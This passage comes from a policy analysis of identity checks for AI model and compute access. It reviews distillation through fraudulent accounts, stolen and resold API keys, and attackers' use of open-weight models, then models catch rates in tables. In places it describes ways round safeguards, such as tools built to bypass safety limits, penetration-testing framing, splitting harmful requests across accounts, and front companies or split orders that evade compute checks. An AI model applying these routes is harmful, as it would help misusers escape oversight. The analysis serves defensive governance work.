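The largest known use of false accounts was distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict using it to build a competitor. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese company that wants access has to hide its identity.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Many of the accounts belonged to proxy services that resold access and replaced accounts when Anthropic banned them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests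 from unrelated customers.

Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared servers. Accounts it attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. The metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

This resembles clustering on the bitcoin ledger and can fail in a similar way. Honest customers of a reseller may share its payment card and servers, so a careless analyst could group them with the distillers. Nobody has published a test of Anthropic's clusters. The accused companies' own records would show which accounts were theirs, but the companies are unlikely to release them.

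In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

An identity check could hinder distillation more than it hinders a single attacker, because the distiller has to pass it thousands of times. At the average American price of 26 cents for a phone code, verifying 24,000 accounts would cost about $6,200. With $15 forged documents and the earlier rough assumptions, getting that many accounts past the weaker document checker would cost about $2.6 million, and getting them past the best one would cost about $41 million. A company training a frontier model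 might pay $2.6 million, but a cost of $41 million would probably make it look for another method.

An organization facing a document check could use fewer accounts more heavily, since 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 each. Using a tenth as many accounts would cut the cost of passing the check by 90%, although each account would stand out more. The organization could also pay real people to open accounts, which a document check can't detect.

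Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. This suggests that vouching is a weak identity check, because an offer meant for students or researchers attracts impostors if the company doesn't confirm with the institution that applicants belong there.

Stricter monitoring also affects users who aren't misusing AI. Avis cites one researcher's worry, from a *Scientific American* article, that companies can't catch the cleverer distillation attempts without invading all their users' privacy.

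### Stolen and resold access

A thief can avoid an identity check by using the account of someone who has already passed it. Programs usually connect to an AI model with an API key, a long secret code that shows which account to bill. Developers sometimes leave these keys in public code by accident, and anyone who copies one can use the account until its owner or the AI company notices.

Microsoft sued a group that it said had collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own (*Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, 2025). Some members built tools to get around the services' safety limits. Others resold the access, with instructions for making harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

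When Microsoft filed the suit in December 2024, it didn't know the defendants' names. A court let it seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group then began to speculate about who the defendants were and to blame one another, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

The verified customers in this case were the victims, and the users who bought the stolen access never had to deal with Microsoft. Microsoft could have used the victims' records to work out whom to warn, but stricter checks on new customers would not have stopped the thieves and might have made stolen accounts more valuable. The better defences were to find leaked keys quickly and to notice sudden changes in how an account was used.

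Thieves can also take API keys directly from developers' computers. Straiker, a company that sells security products, investigated websites that imitated the download pages of Claude Code and other popular tools. Developers who fell for them installed malware that stole passwords, cryptocurrency and API keys for AI tools. The investigation doesn't show how often thieves use the stolen keys to misuse AI.

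By late 2026, resold access was common enough for a government agency to warn about it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It partly blamed the spread of hacking programs such as ARTEX, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. It found little new in the attacks themselves and said ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly all of them.

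A reseller works a little like BestMixer. It sends its customers' requests through the same accounts, so the AI company can't easily tell the customers apart, but the reseller can. If police seized a reseller's server, they might find a list of customers, their payments and perhaps everything they had asked the AI. A KYC rule could require legitimate resellers to check their customers and share the results when asked, as the Commerce Department's proposal would have done for computing power. An illegal reseller would ignore the rule, and some customers probably choose one because it doesn't ask who they are.

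### Open-weight models and how far behind they are

Once a model's files are public, no company controls access to every copy, so the developer can't monitor or ban everyone who uses it, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026). The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it.

Genians found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had used or experimented with language models running on its own machines. Kimsuky had also tried Cursor, a commercial coding tool, so it had not abandoned other companies' services.

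The FBI's evidence on ARTEX covers more attackers. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's small "Flash" models, were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators could examine. The FBI attributes this to their low cost, their adequate skills and the lack of visible safeguards when a user describes the work as penetration testing. ARTEX's developer took it off GitHub on 8 October, but copies and modified versions stayed in circulation. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, some of which may have belonged to legitimate testers.

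In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that attackers also care about privacy. Closed models are available only through the company that runs them, which keeps logs that could later reveal an attacker's methods and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped hold attackers back until GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, became good enough at long tasks to replace closed models.

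The argument is plausible, but the cases give it only mixed support. The criminal in Anthropic's 2025 case used Claude Code for an entire extortion campaign despite the logs. The FBI attributes the popularity of Chinese models to cost and safeguards, and doesn't mention logging. The Korean attacker probably used DeepSeek through a reseller, which could also have kept logs. Switching models also wouldn't have prevented the mistake that exposed the attacker, because Claude Code had saved the session histories on the attacker's own server.

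Identity checks on closed models can achieve less when open-weight models are nearly as good, and the gap is small. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on a general set of benchmarks. For hacking, the research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). AISI also found a larger gap on whole attacks against a practice network than on single narrow tasks, although it considers its practice-network results weaker evidence.

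Suppose a closed model released in January can find a kind of flaw that no earlier model could, and its maker checks every user's identity. If open-weight models lag six months behind, people who avoid the check will be able to download something equally capable around July. Software companies can use those months to fix flaws before more attackers find them. But identity checks can't keep attackers from using skills that open-weight models already have, and these were apparently enough to break into Korean banks. The attacker mainly used a cheap model that was much less capable than the best available.

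Using an open-weight model can still involve a business. The most capable ones need several expensive chips, and many people will rent those chips or pay another company to run the model. The compute provider could then check the customer. These checks would need a much lower threshold than the November 2026 export rule, and there would be many more compute providers to supervise than leading AI companies.

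### What a customer record would have added

The table lists what a KYC record might have contributed in each case. The last column is a judgement, because no court or company has tested it.

| Case | Route | What exposed it | What a KYC record would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | Apparently an ordinary account | Anthropic's investigation | Possibly a name |
| Forged military identity card, 2025 | ChatGPT, kind of account unknown | The phishing emails | Probably little against a state group |
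| Group sued by Microsoft | Stolen credentials, then resale | Microsoft's investigation; members blamed each other | The victims' names |
| Distillation from Claude | False accounts in bulk, many through resellers | Shared payments, timing and technical data | Few real names, but a higher cost per account |
| Attacks in four countries, 2026 | Claude Code and DeepSeek, source of access unknown | An open directory | Unclear |
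| Thefts from cryptocurrency businesses | Several AI agents, source of access unknown | An open directory | Unclear |
| South Korean banks, 2026 | Probably a reseller for DeepSeek; otherwise unknown | Open directories | Little at DeepSeek; possibly a name at a hosting company |
| Kimsuky's own models | Open-weight models | Genians' analysis of the group's attacks | Nothing, for those models |

No published account of these cases credits an identity document with exposing the misuse. Identity checks may still be useful, since few AI companies required them at the time and police may have used customer records without saying so. In the crypto cases, too, an identity record usually became useful only after something else had led investigators to the account.

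Like court files, the table includes only misuse that somebody detected and chose to publish, so it can't show how common each route is. It is most likely to leave out sophisticated misusers. Three of the eight cases came to light because an attacker left a folder open, and searching for open folders misses attackers who secure theirs. The FBI's information about which models attackers prefer has the same weakness if it comes mainly from badly secured installations.

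The table probably leaves out small offences as well. A company has reason to publish a report about a campaign against 17 organisations, but not one about a customer who was banned for asking for a single phishing email. Such customers could easily outnumber everyone in the table, and many may have signed up in their own names.

Most of these reports also come from companies with something to gain. CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it describes. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, and Avis cites an observation in *Scientific American* that AI companies' most obvious interest in the subject is protecting their lead. The companies may well have their facts right, but they choose which cases and details to publish. They rarely disclose whether an account had passed an identity check and, if so, whether the name was real, which is the information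 that matters most here.

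## An estimate of who identity checks for AI would catch

An identity check catches someone who misuses AI only if they use a provider that checks, the recorded identity leads to the real person, somebody notices the misuse, and somebody follows up the record in time. Nobody has measured how likely any of these steps is for AI, so an estimate has to combine guesses with indirect evidence, much of it from cryptocurrency.

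Under middle assumptions, identity checks on ordinary AI accounts would catch about 11% of careless misusers, 3% of inconsistent ones and 0.1% of sophisticated ones. Checks on large-scale rental of computing power would catch about 48%, 18% and 1%, respectively. All of these estimates could be wrong by a lot.

### How the four chances combine

"Caught" here means that somebody with the power to act, such as the police or an export-control agency, learns who the misuser is and does something about it. Refusing a forbidden company that applied under its own name therefore counts, but banning an account in a false name doesn't.

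The share of misusers caught is

M × N × D × F

where

- M is the chance that the misuser meets a check
- N is the chance that the name on record leads to the real person
- D is the chance that somebody detects the misuse
- F is the chance that somebody follows up in time

Each chance applies only to the people left after the previous step. If 80% of misusers meet a check, 90% of those give a usable name, a provider detects 30% of those, and police follow up on half of those detected, then police follow up on 10.8% of all misusers. The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so even a perfect passport check catches few people if misuse is rarely detected.

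The estimate has to treat the three types of misuser separately, because multiplying averages gives the wrong answer. Suppose each of the four steps needed to catch a misuser has a 90% chance of working on half of them and a 10% chance of working on the other half. Police would catch about 66% of the first half and almost none of the second, or 33% overall. Using the average chance of 50% at each step would give only 6%.

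The estimate also assumes stronger rules than any now in force. For ordinary accounts, it assumes every large American AI company checks an identity document and a live selfie for every user, including those on free plans. For large-scale rental, it assumes providers in the US and allied countries identify big customers and their real owners, much as Egan and Heim proposed. Actual practice is much lighter. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said the company required ID only from a small subset of users, whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

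### Getting around the check

The Tornado Cash sanctions are the best crypto evidence on how many people evade a rule. Deposits fell by about three-quarters after the sanctions, but many large thieves still used the mixer. The most determined criminals were evidently willing to break the rule to use a service that didn't check identities.

Avoiding a check should be easier with AI, because there is nothing to cash out. Someone who asks a model for malware has what they wanted as soon as the model answers. (If they use the malware to steal money, they may still run into a bank's or an exchange's checks later, but an AI rule would deserve no credit for that.)

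They can also download a model. Since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, a check restricts access only to fairly new capabilities. Others will buy resold access or steal an account. The estimate counts all of these people as never meeting a check, even if the reseller or the victim once passed one. Careless misusers will probably use an account they already have, so M is much higher for them.

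For a company that wants to train a frontier model, the alternatives are worse. Egan and Heim point out that an order this large costs tens of millions of dollars, and that the customer usually has to negotiate it with a sales team. Chips are so scarce that customers have to request them in advance, and developers prefer one large, closely connected cluster. Egan and Heim therefore expected most customers to be either far below or far above the threshold.

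Splitting the work across providers could change that. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that newer training methods have made splitting significantly more feasible because they need less communication between chips, though it is uncertain how often anyone will try. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the cost of evading a threshold this way rises steeply with model size, but doesn't think cost alone will stop a well-funded developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can also try others, including some in countries without a know-your-customer rule.

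Providers could look for split orders by comparing their customer lists. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the others. A provider would learn that a customer near the threshold was also renting heavily elsewhere. But if a customer rents through a different shell company at each provider, the comparison finds nothing unless both providers have identified the same real owner.

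Heim and Egan also want the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on how much computing power American providers rent to each region. A sudden rise in small rentals from one country might be a sign of splitting, but officials couldn't tell from the figures which customers were responsible.

A large developer could instead buy its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule makes this somewhat harder by also requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. US-based companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

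Countries also have to want such rules. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, that KYC for cloud companies conflicts with other regulation, such as privacy law. If many countries agree, customers will still be able to rent compute in many places without an identity check.

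### Whether the name leads to a real person

In the crypto court cases, exchange records identified people who had signed up under their own names, while using a false name led only to the account being frozen. N is therefore high for careless misusers, almost by definition, though some will use a parent's or an employer's account. It is low for sophisticated misusers, because a forged document can be bought for $15 and a willing stand-in can pass a check with a genuine one. Police might still occasionally trace the buyer through a stand-in.

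Misusers who hide their identity only some of the time are harder to judge. On bitcoin's public ledger, one slip can expose everything connected to it, as James Zhong's $800 payment seems to have done. AI use has no such ledger, so if somebody misuses AI through nine false accounts and a real one, the real account exposes only what they did there, unless the company can link it to the others. The same carelessness should therefore be less dangerous to an AI misuser than to a bitcoin thief.

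Large compute customers are companies, which can hide behind other companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers checking whether a customer's line of business fits its stated use of computing power, but says this would probably fail against sophisticated actors, who could set up or buy a front company whose business would explain the order. Findley and colleagues' test emails showed how easily someone can get such a company without giving a name.

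The small number of buyers makes thorough checks more practical. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that providers could borrow banks' "enhanced due diligence" for risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. A provider could do this for fifty companies, but not for ten million chatbot users.

### Whether anybody notices

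Crypto is a poor guide to detecting misuse of AI compute, because thefts of crypto are easy to notice. An exchange knows when its customers' bitcoins are stolen, and anyone can see the coins move on the public blockchain. The audits of Chainalysis don't help either, because they covered services that investigators already knew about.

An AI company's big advantage is that it can see what customers ask its models to do. Anthropic used this to connect attacks on 17 organisations. But outsiders found several of the other known cases first, and no company publishes the share of misuse it misses. Some customers also arrange for the company to see less. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI offers options that leave customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs or retain no data at all.

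A misuser can also spread a harmful project across requests that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studies defences that track a user's requests over time, and assumes that the provider can tie those requests to a stable identifier such as an account. Someone who keeps opening new accounts can evade these defences, so the paper suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts more expensive. A check may therefore raise D as well as N, even if nobody ever gives the police the customer's name.

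Compute providers see much less. They know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but normally can't look at the code or data. Heim and colleagues describe software that uses technical measurements, such as chip activity, to sort jobs into types. Researchers trained such classifiers on more than 3,000 jobs and reached 95% accuracy at telling apart ten kinds of AI model. But the researchers ran most of the labelled jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifiers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no one has systematically tested such classifiers on deliberately disguised jobs.

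Physical limits make some ways of disguising training difficult. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the stage of training in which a model learns from its errors takes about twice as many operations as the stage that produces an answer, so it uses more energy. The paper also notes that catching a training job split across providers depends on each provider recognising its own piece. This defence fails if customers can disguise the pieces.

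Even a perfect classifier would only show that somebody was training a model, which is legal. This matters less under the November 2026 rule, because a provider that learns who owns the customer has already found the problem. But ownership isn't enough to identify a weapons project, and the project may not be large. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that developing weapons of mass destruction may not take exceptional computing power. Similarly, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests that hunting for software flaws with AI is unlikely to use enough computing power to stand out to a cloud provider.

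### Whether anybody follows up in time

Crypto investigators can work slowly because the ledger is permanent, but AI companies delete records. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google's Vertex AI keeps them for 90 days as standard and 60 days for certain advanced models.

Suppose someone uses a model to plan a break-in on 1 March and the victim discovers it on 15 May, 75 days later. The AI company could still identify the account if it keeps logs for 90 days, but not if it keeps them for 30 or 60, unless it had already spotted the requests and saved them. It might still have the customer's passport on file, but it would have nothing to distinguish that passport from the millions of others it holds.

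Police also have limited time. The BestMixer wiretap exposed thousands of transactions, but only one arrest is publicly known to have followed from an IP address, though there may well have been others. Even with a name and address, police probably won't pursue everyone who asks a chatbot for a phishing email, and they may be unable to do anything if the person is in North Korea.

For most account misuse, catching someone "in time" can't mean catching them before the harm. A scam message does its damage within hours, and identifying its author months later won't help the victim. Training a large model takes weeks or months, which leaves much more time to act. Heim and Egan stress that a provider can shut off rented computing power at any stage, whereas a government can't recall a chip once it has been exported. A check on a large compute customer could therefore stop a project partway through,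 much as exchanges sometimes freeze stolen coins before a thief can spend them.

### The estimate for ordinary accounts

Each cell gives low, middle and high values as percentages. An inferred value is based on evidence from a related situation, and an assumed value is a judgement with little evidence. None of the inputs is measured, because nobody has counted these things among people who misuse AI.

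| Ordinary model access | Careless | Inconsistent | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets a check (M) | 60 / 80 / 95, assumed | 40 / 60 / 80, assumed | 10 / 30 / 50, inferred |
| Name leads to the person (N) | 80 / 90 / 98, inferred | 20 / 50 / 70, assumed | 1 / 5 / 20, inferred |
| Misuse detected (D) | 5 / 30 / 70, assumed | 5 / 25 / 60, assumed | 5 / 20 / 50, assumed |
| Followed up in time (F) | 20 / 50 / 80, assumed | 20 / 40 / 70, assumed | 10 / 30 / 60, assumed |
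| **Caught** | **0.5 / 11 / 52** | **0.08 / 3 / 24** | **0.0005 / 0.09 / 3** |

The inferred values are based on the court cases, the tests of forged documents, and the known use of resellers and open-weight models. The detection values are fairly similar across the three types because someone who hides their name hasn't necessarily hidden what they ask for.

The low and high results are outer limits. The low result requires every input to be at its worst at once, which is unlikely. The middle result isn't an average, and it would double from 11% if AI companies detected 60% of careless misuse.

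The share of misusers that identity checks would catch depends on how many belong to each type. If misusers resembled BestMixer's returning customers, roughly 40% would be careless, 12% inconsistent and 48% sophisticated, and checks would catch about 5% of all misusers. That mix is probably too pessimistic, since hiding an IP address is much easier than getting past an identity check. If 80% were careless, 15% inconsistent and 5% sophisticated, checks would catch about 9%. In both cases, more than nine in ten of the people caught would be careless.

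### The estimate for large-scale compute rental

Here the misusers are organisations. A careless one rents in its own name. An inconsistent one uses a subsidiary or front company but leaves a visible link, such as a shared director. A sophisticated one uses clean front companies every time or splits its orders.

| Large-scale compute rental | Careless | Inconsistent | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
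| Meets a check (M) | 70 / 90 / 98, inferred | 40 / 70 / 90, assumed | 10 / 30 / 60, assumed |
| Name leads to the organisation (N) | 90 / 95 / 99, inferred | 30 / 60 / 85, inferred | 5 / 20 / 50, inferred |
| Misuse detected (D) | 40 / 70 / 95, inferred | 30 / 60 / 90, assumed | 10 / 40 / 70, assumed |
| Followed up in time (F) | 50 / 80 / 95, assumed | 40 / 70 / 90, assumed | 20 / 50 / 80, assumed |
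| **Caught** | **13 / 48 / 88** | **1.4 / 18 / 62** | **0.01 / 1.2 / 17** |

These values are higher because there are few sellers, orders are easy to notice, and the provider has time to act. They also depend on the misuse being something a provider could recognise, such as a forbidden owner or an unreported training run. A provider would be much less likely to detect a weapons project small enough to look like ordinary research, so the table's values would be too high for that case.

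There may be only a handful of such organisations in the world, so 18% is better read as the chance of catching any given one than as the share of a large group that would be caught. If there were three inconsistent misusers, the rule would miss all three about 55% of the time on the middle assumptions.

Careless misusers may also be almost nonexistent at this scale, because a foreign military that can spend $50 million on computing power can usually afford a lawyer and knows it is on a list. The 48% figure therefore applies to the group that a government has least reason to expect.

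### Which input matters most

Varying each input from its low to its high value, while holding the others at their middle values, shows which one affects the estimate most.

| Setting and type | Input with the largest effect | Share caught, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, careless | Detection | 1.8% to 25% |
| Accounts, inconsistent | Detection | 0.6% to 7% |
| Accounts, sophisticated | A name that leads to the person | 0.02% to 0.4% |
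| Compute, careless | Detection | 27% to 65% |
| Compute, inconsistent | Detection, with the name close behind | 9% to 26% |
| Compute, sophisticated | A name that leads to the organisation | 0.3% to 3% |

An input has a large effect here partly because its range is wide, and detection has a wide range because nobody knows its value. So the table reflects gaps in what is known as much as it shows where spending would help.

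The estimate is still useful for deciding what to fix. Raising N for careless account holders from 90% to 98% would increase the share caught from 10.8% to 11.8%. Raising detection from 30% to 40% instead would increase it to 14.4%. An AI company that wants to catch more careless misusers should probably improve its monitoring before its identity checks.

For sophisticated misusers, whether the check gets their real name has the largest effect on the estimate. But even if identity checks never failed and stand-ins never worked, the middle case for accounts would be only 1.8%, because most of these people would avoid the check and most of the rest would go unnoticed.

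### False alarms among ten million customers

Detection also has to leave innocent people alone. Suppose an AI company has 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 are misusers. Its monitoring flags half of the misusers and 0.1% of everybody else:

- misusers flagged: 1,000 × 0.5 = 500
- innocent customers flagged: 9,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- share of flags that are right: 500 / 10,500 ≈ 4.8%

About one flagged customer in 21 is a misuser, even though the monitoring wrongly flags only one innocent customer in a thousand. If the company sent every flag to the police with the customer's passport attached, it would be reporting about 10,000 innocent people.

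Catching more of the misusers hardly helps. If the monitoring flagged all 1,000, the share of correct flags would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise that share to 33%. For half of the flags to be correct, the company could flag only about one in 20,000 innocent customers.

Human review can do some of this work. At twenty minutes each, 10,500 reviews would take 3,500 hours, or about two people working for a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. If the reviewers confirmed 80% of the misusers and wrongly confirmed 5% of the innocent people, they would send police the names of 400 misusers and 500 innocent people, so 44% of the names would be right. Review would also reduce the share of misusers the company catches from 50% to 40%.

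An identity check doesn't improve these figures much, because confirming that a security researcher's passport is genuine does little to show whether their odd request was honest. The check mostly makes a mistake more serious.

A company could reduce the harm by checking only the people its monitoring has flagged, as Anthropic's spokesperson described. In this example, about 10,500 people would have to show a passport instead of 10 million, and anyone who stole the records would get about a thousandth as many. But a flagged misuser can leave rather than show a passport. The company would be rid of them for now but wouldn't learn their name, so this approach protects the service better than it helps the police.

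The problem is much smaller for large-scale rental. With 200 customers, two misusers, a 50% chance of flagging each misuser and a 5% false-positive rate, a provider would expect one correct flag and ten wrong ones. About 9% of flags would be correct, which is nearly as bad as before, but a government team can investigate eleven companies properly. Heim and colleagues still worry that a 5% error rate may be too high, given what can happen to a customer wrongly reported to a regulator.

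### What billing records already show

The 11% for careless account holders isn't all due to KYC, because providers already know a lot about their customers. Heim and colleagues list what compute providers typically collect:

- names, email addresses, phone numbers and sometimes government ID
- card and bank details, and tax numbers
- IP addresses, time zones, device types and language settings

They warn that customers can fake much of this. Customers can't easily fake technical billing details, such as how many chips they used and for how many hours, so a provider's records are more reliable about what a customer bought than about who the customer is.

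By definition, a careless misuser has paid with their own card, so police can get the name from the bank. The estimate of what a KYC rule adds assumes that existing records would identify 80% of careless misusers, 35% of inconsistent ones and 3% of sophisticated ones, and that KYC would raise these shares to 90%, 50% and 5%. The values for M below are also assumed. The percentages fit paying customers best. KYC would add more for free accounts, which may have only an email address or a phone number behind them.

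The rule would also drive some misusers away. Suppose that without it, 85% of careless, 80% of inconsistent and 50% of sophisticated misusers would use a large American provider. With the rule, those shares fall to 80%, 60% and 30% in the middle case.

| Ordinary accounts, middle case | Existing records | KYC, if nobody leaves | KYC, if some leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 10.2% | 11.5% | 10.8% |
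| Inconsistent | 2.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Sophisticated | 0.09% | 0.15% | 0.09% |

So KYC would catch about six more careless misusers in every thousand, two more inconsistent ones, and nobody else. The exact numbers don't mean much, but the reason they are small does. A check raises the number of people caught only if it improves names by a larger proportion than it reduces custom:

M₁ × N₁ > M₀ × N₀

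where 0 means before the rule and 1 means after it. For inconsistent misusers, the rule makes a usable name 43% more likely but also drives a quarter of them to places where the company has no records on them whatsoever. Those two effects nearly cancel out.

The calculation leaves out two possible benefits of KYC. A verified name might make police more willing to open a case, which would raise F. A check might also stop banned customers from coming straight back, which would raise D. If the check lifted detection of careless misuse from 30% to 35%, the share caught would be 12.6% instead of 10.8%, a bigger gain than the one from better names.

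In large-scale rental, KYC adds little for an organisation that rents in its own name, since a sales team has already met it and checked that it can pay. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies may already do something close to KYC for this reason. KYC would help mainly by identifying the owners behind a company. If existing records would lead to the real organisation for 35% of inconsistent misusers, and a KYC rule would raise this share (N) to 60%, the share caught would rise from about 10% to 18%, assuming nobody left. For sophisticated misusers, raising N from 10% to 20% would increase the share caught only from 0.6% to 1.2%.

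Collecting this shouldn't be a great burden. Egan and Heim note that companies already have to give their banks much the same information about their owners.

### Catching people and putting them off

KYC would not catch the misusers who leave, but some of them may give up. On the middle assumptions, out of every 1,000 inconsistent misusers, KYC would catch two more and make 200 leave. If a quarter of those 200 gave up, KYC would have stopped 50 people, far more than it caught. If all 200 switched to an open-weight model, it would have stopped none of them, and the AI company could no longer see what they were doing.

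The crypto record doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how many of the people who left Tornado Cash were criminals, or how many of those criminals stopped laundering money.

Delay also helps somewhat, because it gives defenders time to prepare for attacks that need the newest capabilities, but it doesn't help against scams that a two-year-old model could write.

Checks also put off honest customers, who far outnumber misusers. If 1% of 10 million customers left because they didn't want to show a passport, that would be 100,000 people, a hundred times all the misusers in the example. Most would lose only some convenience, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But any claim that a rule "reduced suspicious accounts by half" should come with a count of the other customers who left.

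Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, and they may not know the real odds. A passport request could scare off someone who had only a 3% chance of being caught. But many of BestMixer's customers didn't bother to use a VPN. Careless people like these are the easiest to catch, but they may also be the hardest to deter because they aren't thinking about getting caught.

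### Whether cryptocurrency is a fair comparison

The best argument for using the crypto record is that no comparable record exists, and much of what it shows concerns people more than technology. Most of BestMixer's returning customers had settled habits, and Ilya Lichtenstein, who laundered the Bitfinex bitcoins, used his own name even though he could get false ones. There is no obvious reason to expect people to be more consistent when they misuse a chatbot. The low values for sophisticated misusers also don't depend on crypto alone, because tests of company-formation firms and document checkers support them too.

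However, the best-known crypto successes relied on the public ledger and the need to cash out, neither of which AI has. Without them, the exchanges' records on Zhong and Lichtenstein might never have been used. Crypto also offers almost no evidence on how often an AI company notices misuse, which is where the estimate most needs help. The customers differ too, since thousands of engineers will know about a company's rental of 10,000 chips, unlike the transactions people pay a mixer to hide.

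The objections mean that we can't copy any crypto percentage straight into a forecast for AI. The crypto record is still useful, because the direction of the error is often clear. Ordinary AI accounts have no ledger and their logs are short-lived, so their users should be harder to trace than crypto users were. A method that failed against careful bitcoin users will therefore probably fail against careful AI users too. AI companies have the advantage of seeing what customers ask for, but this helps them notice misuse rather than identify who is behind a false name.

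For large-scale compute, the experience of banks and company-formation firms is a better guide than mixers. The buyers are companies, the sellers can take weeks to investigate them, and the main way to hide is behind another company. That experience suggests that a provider will learn who really owns a customer only if it insists on knowing and refuses the order when it can't find out.
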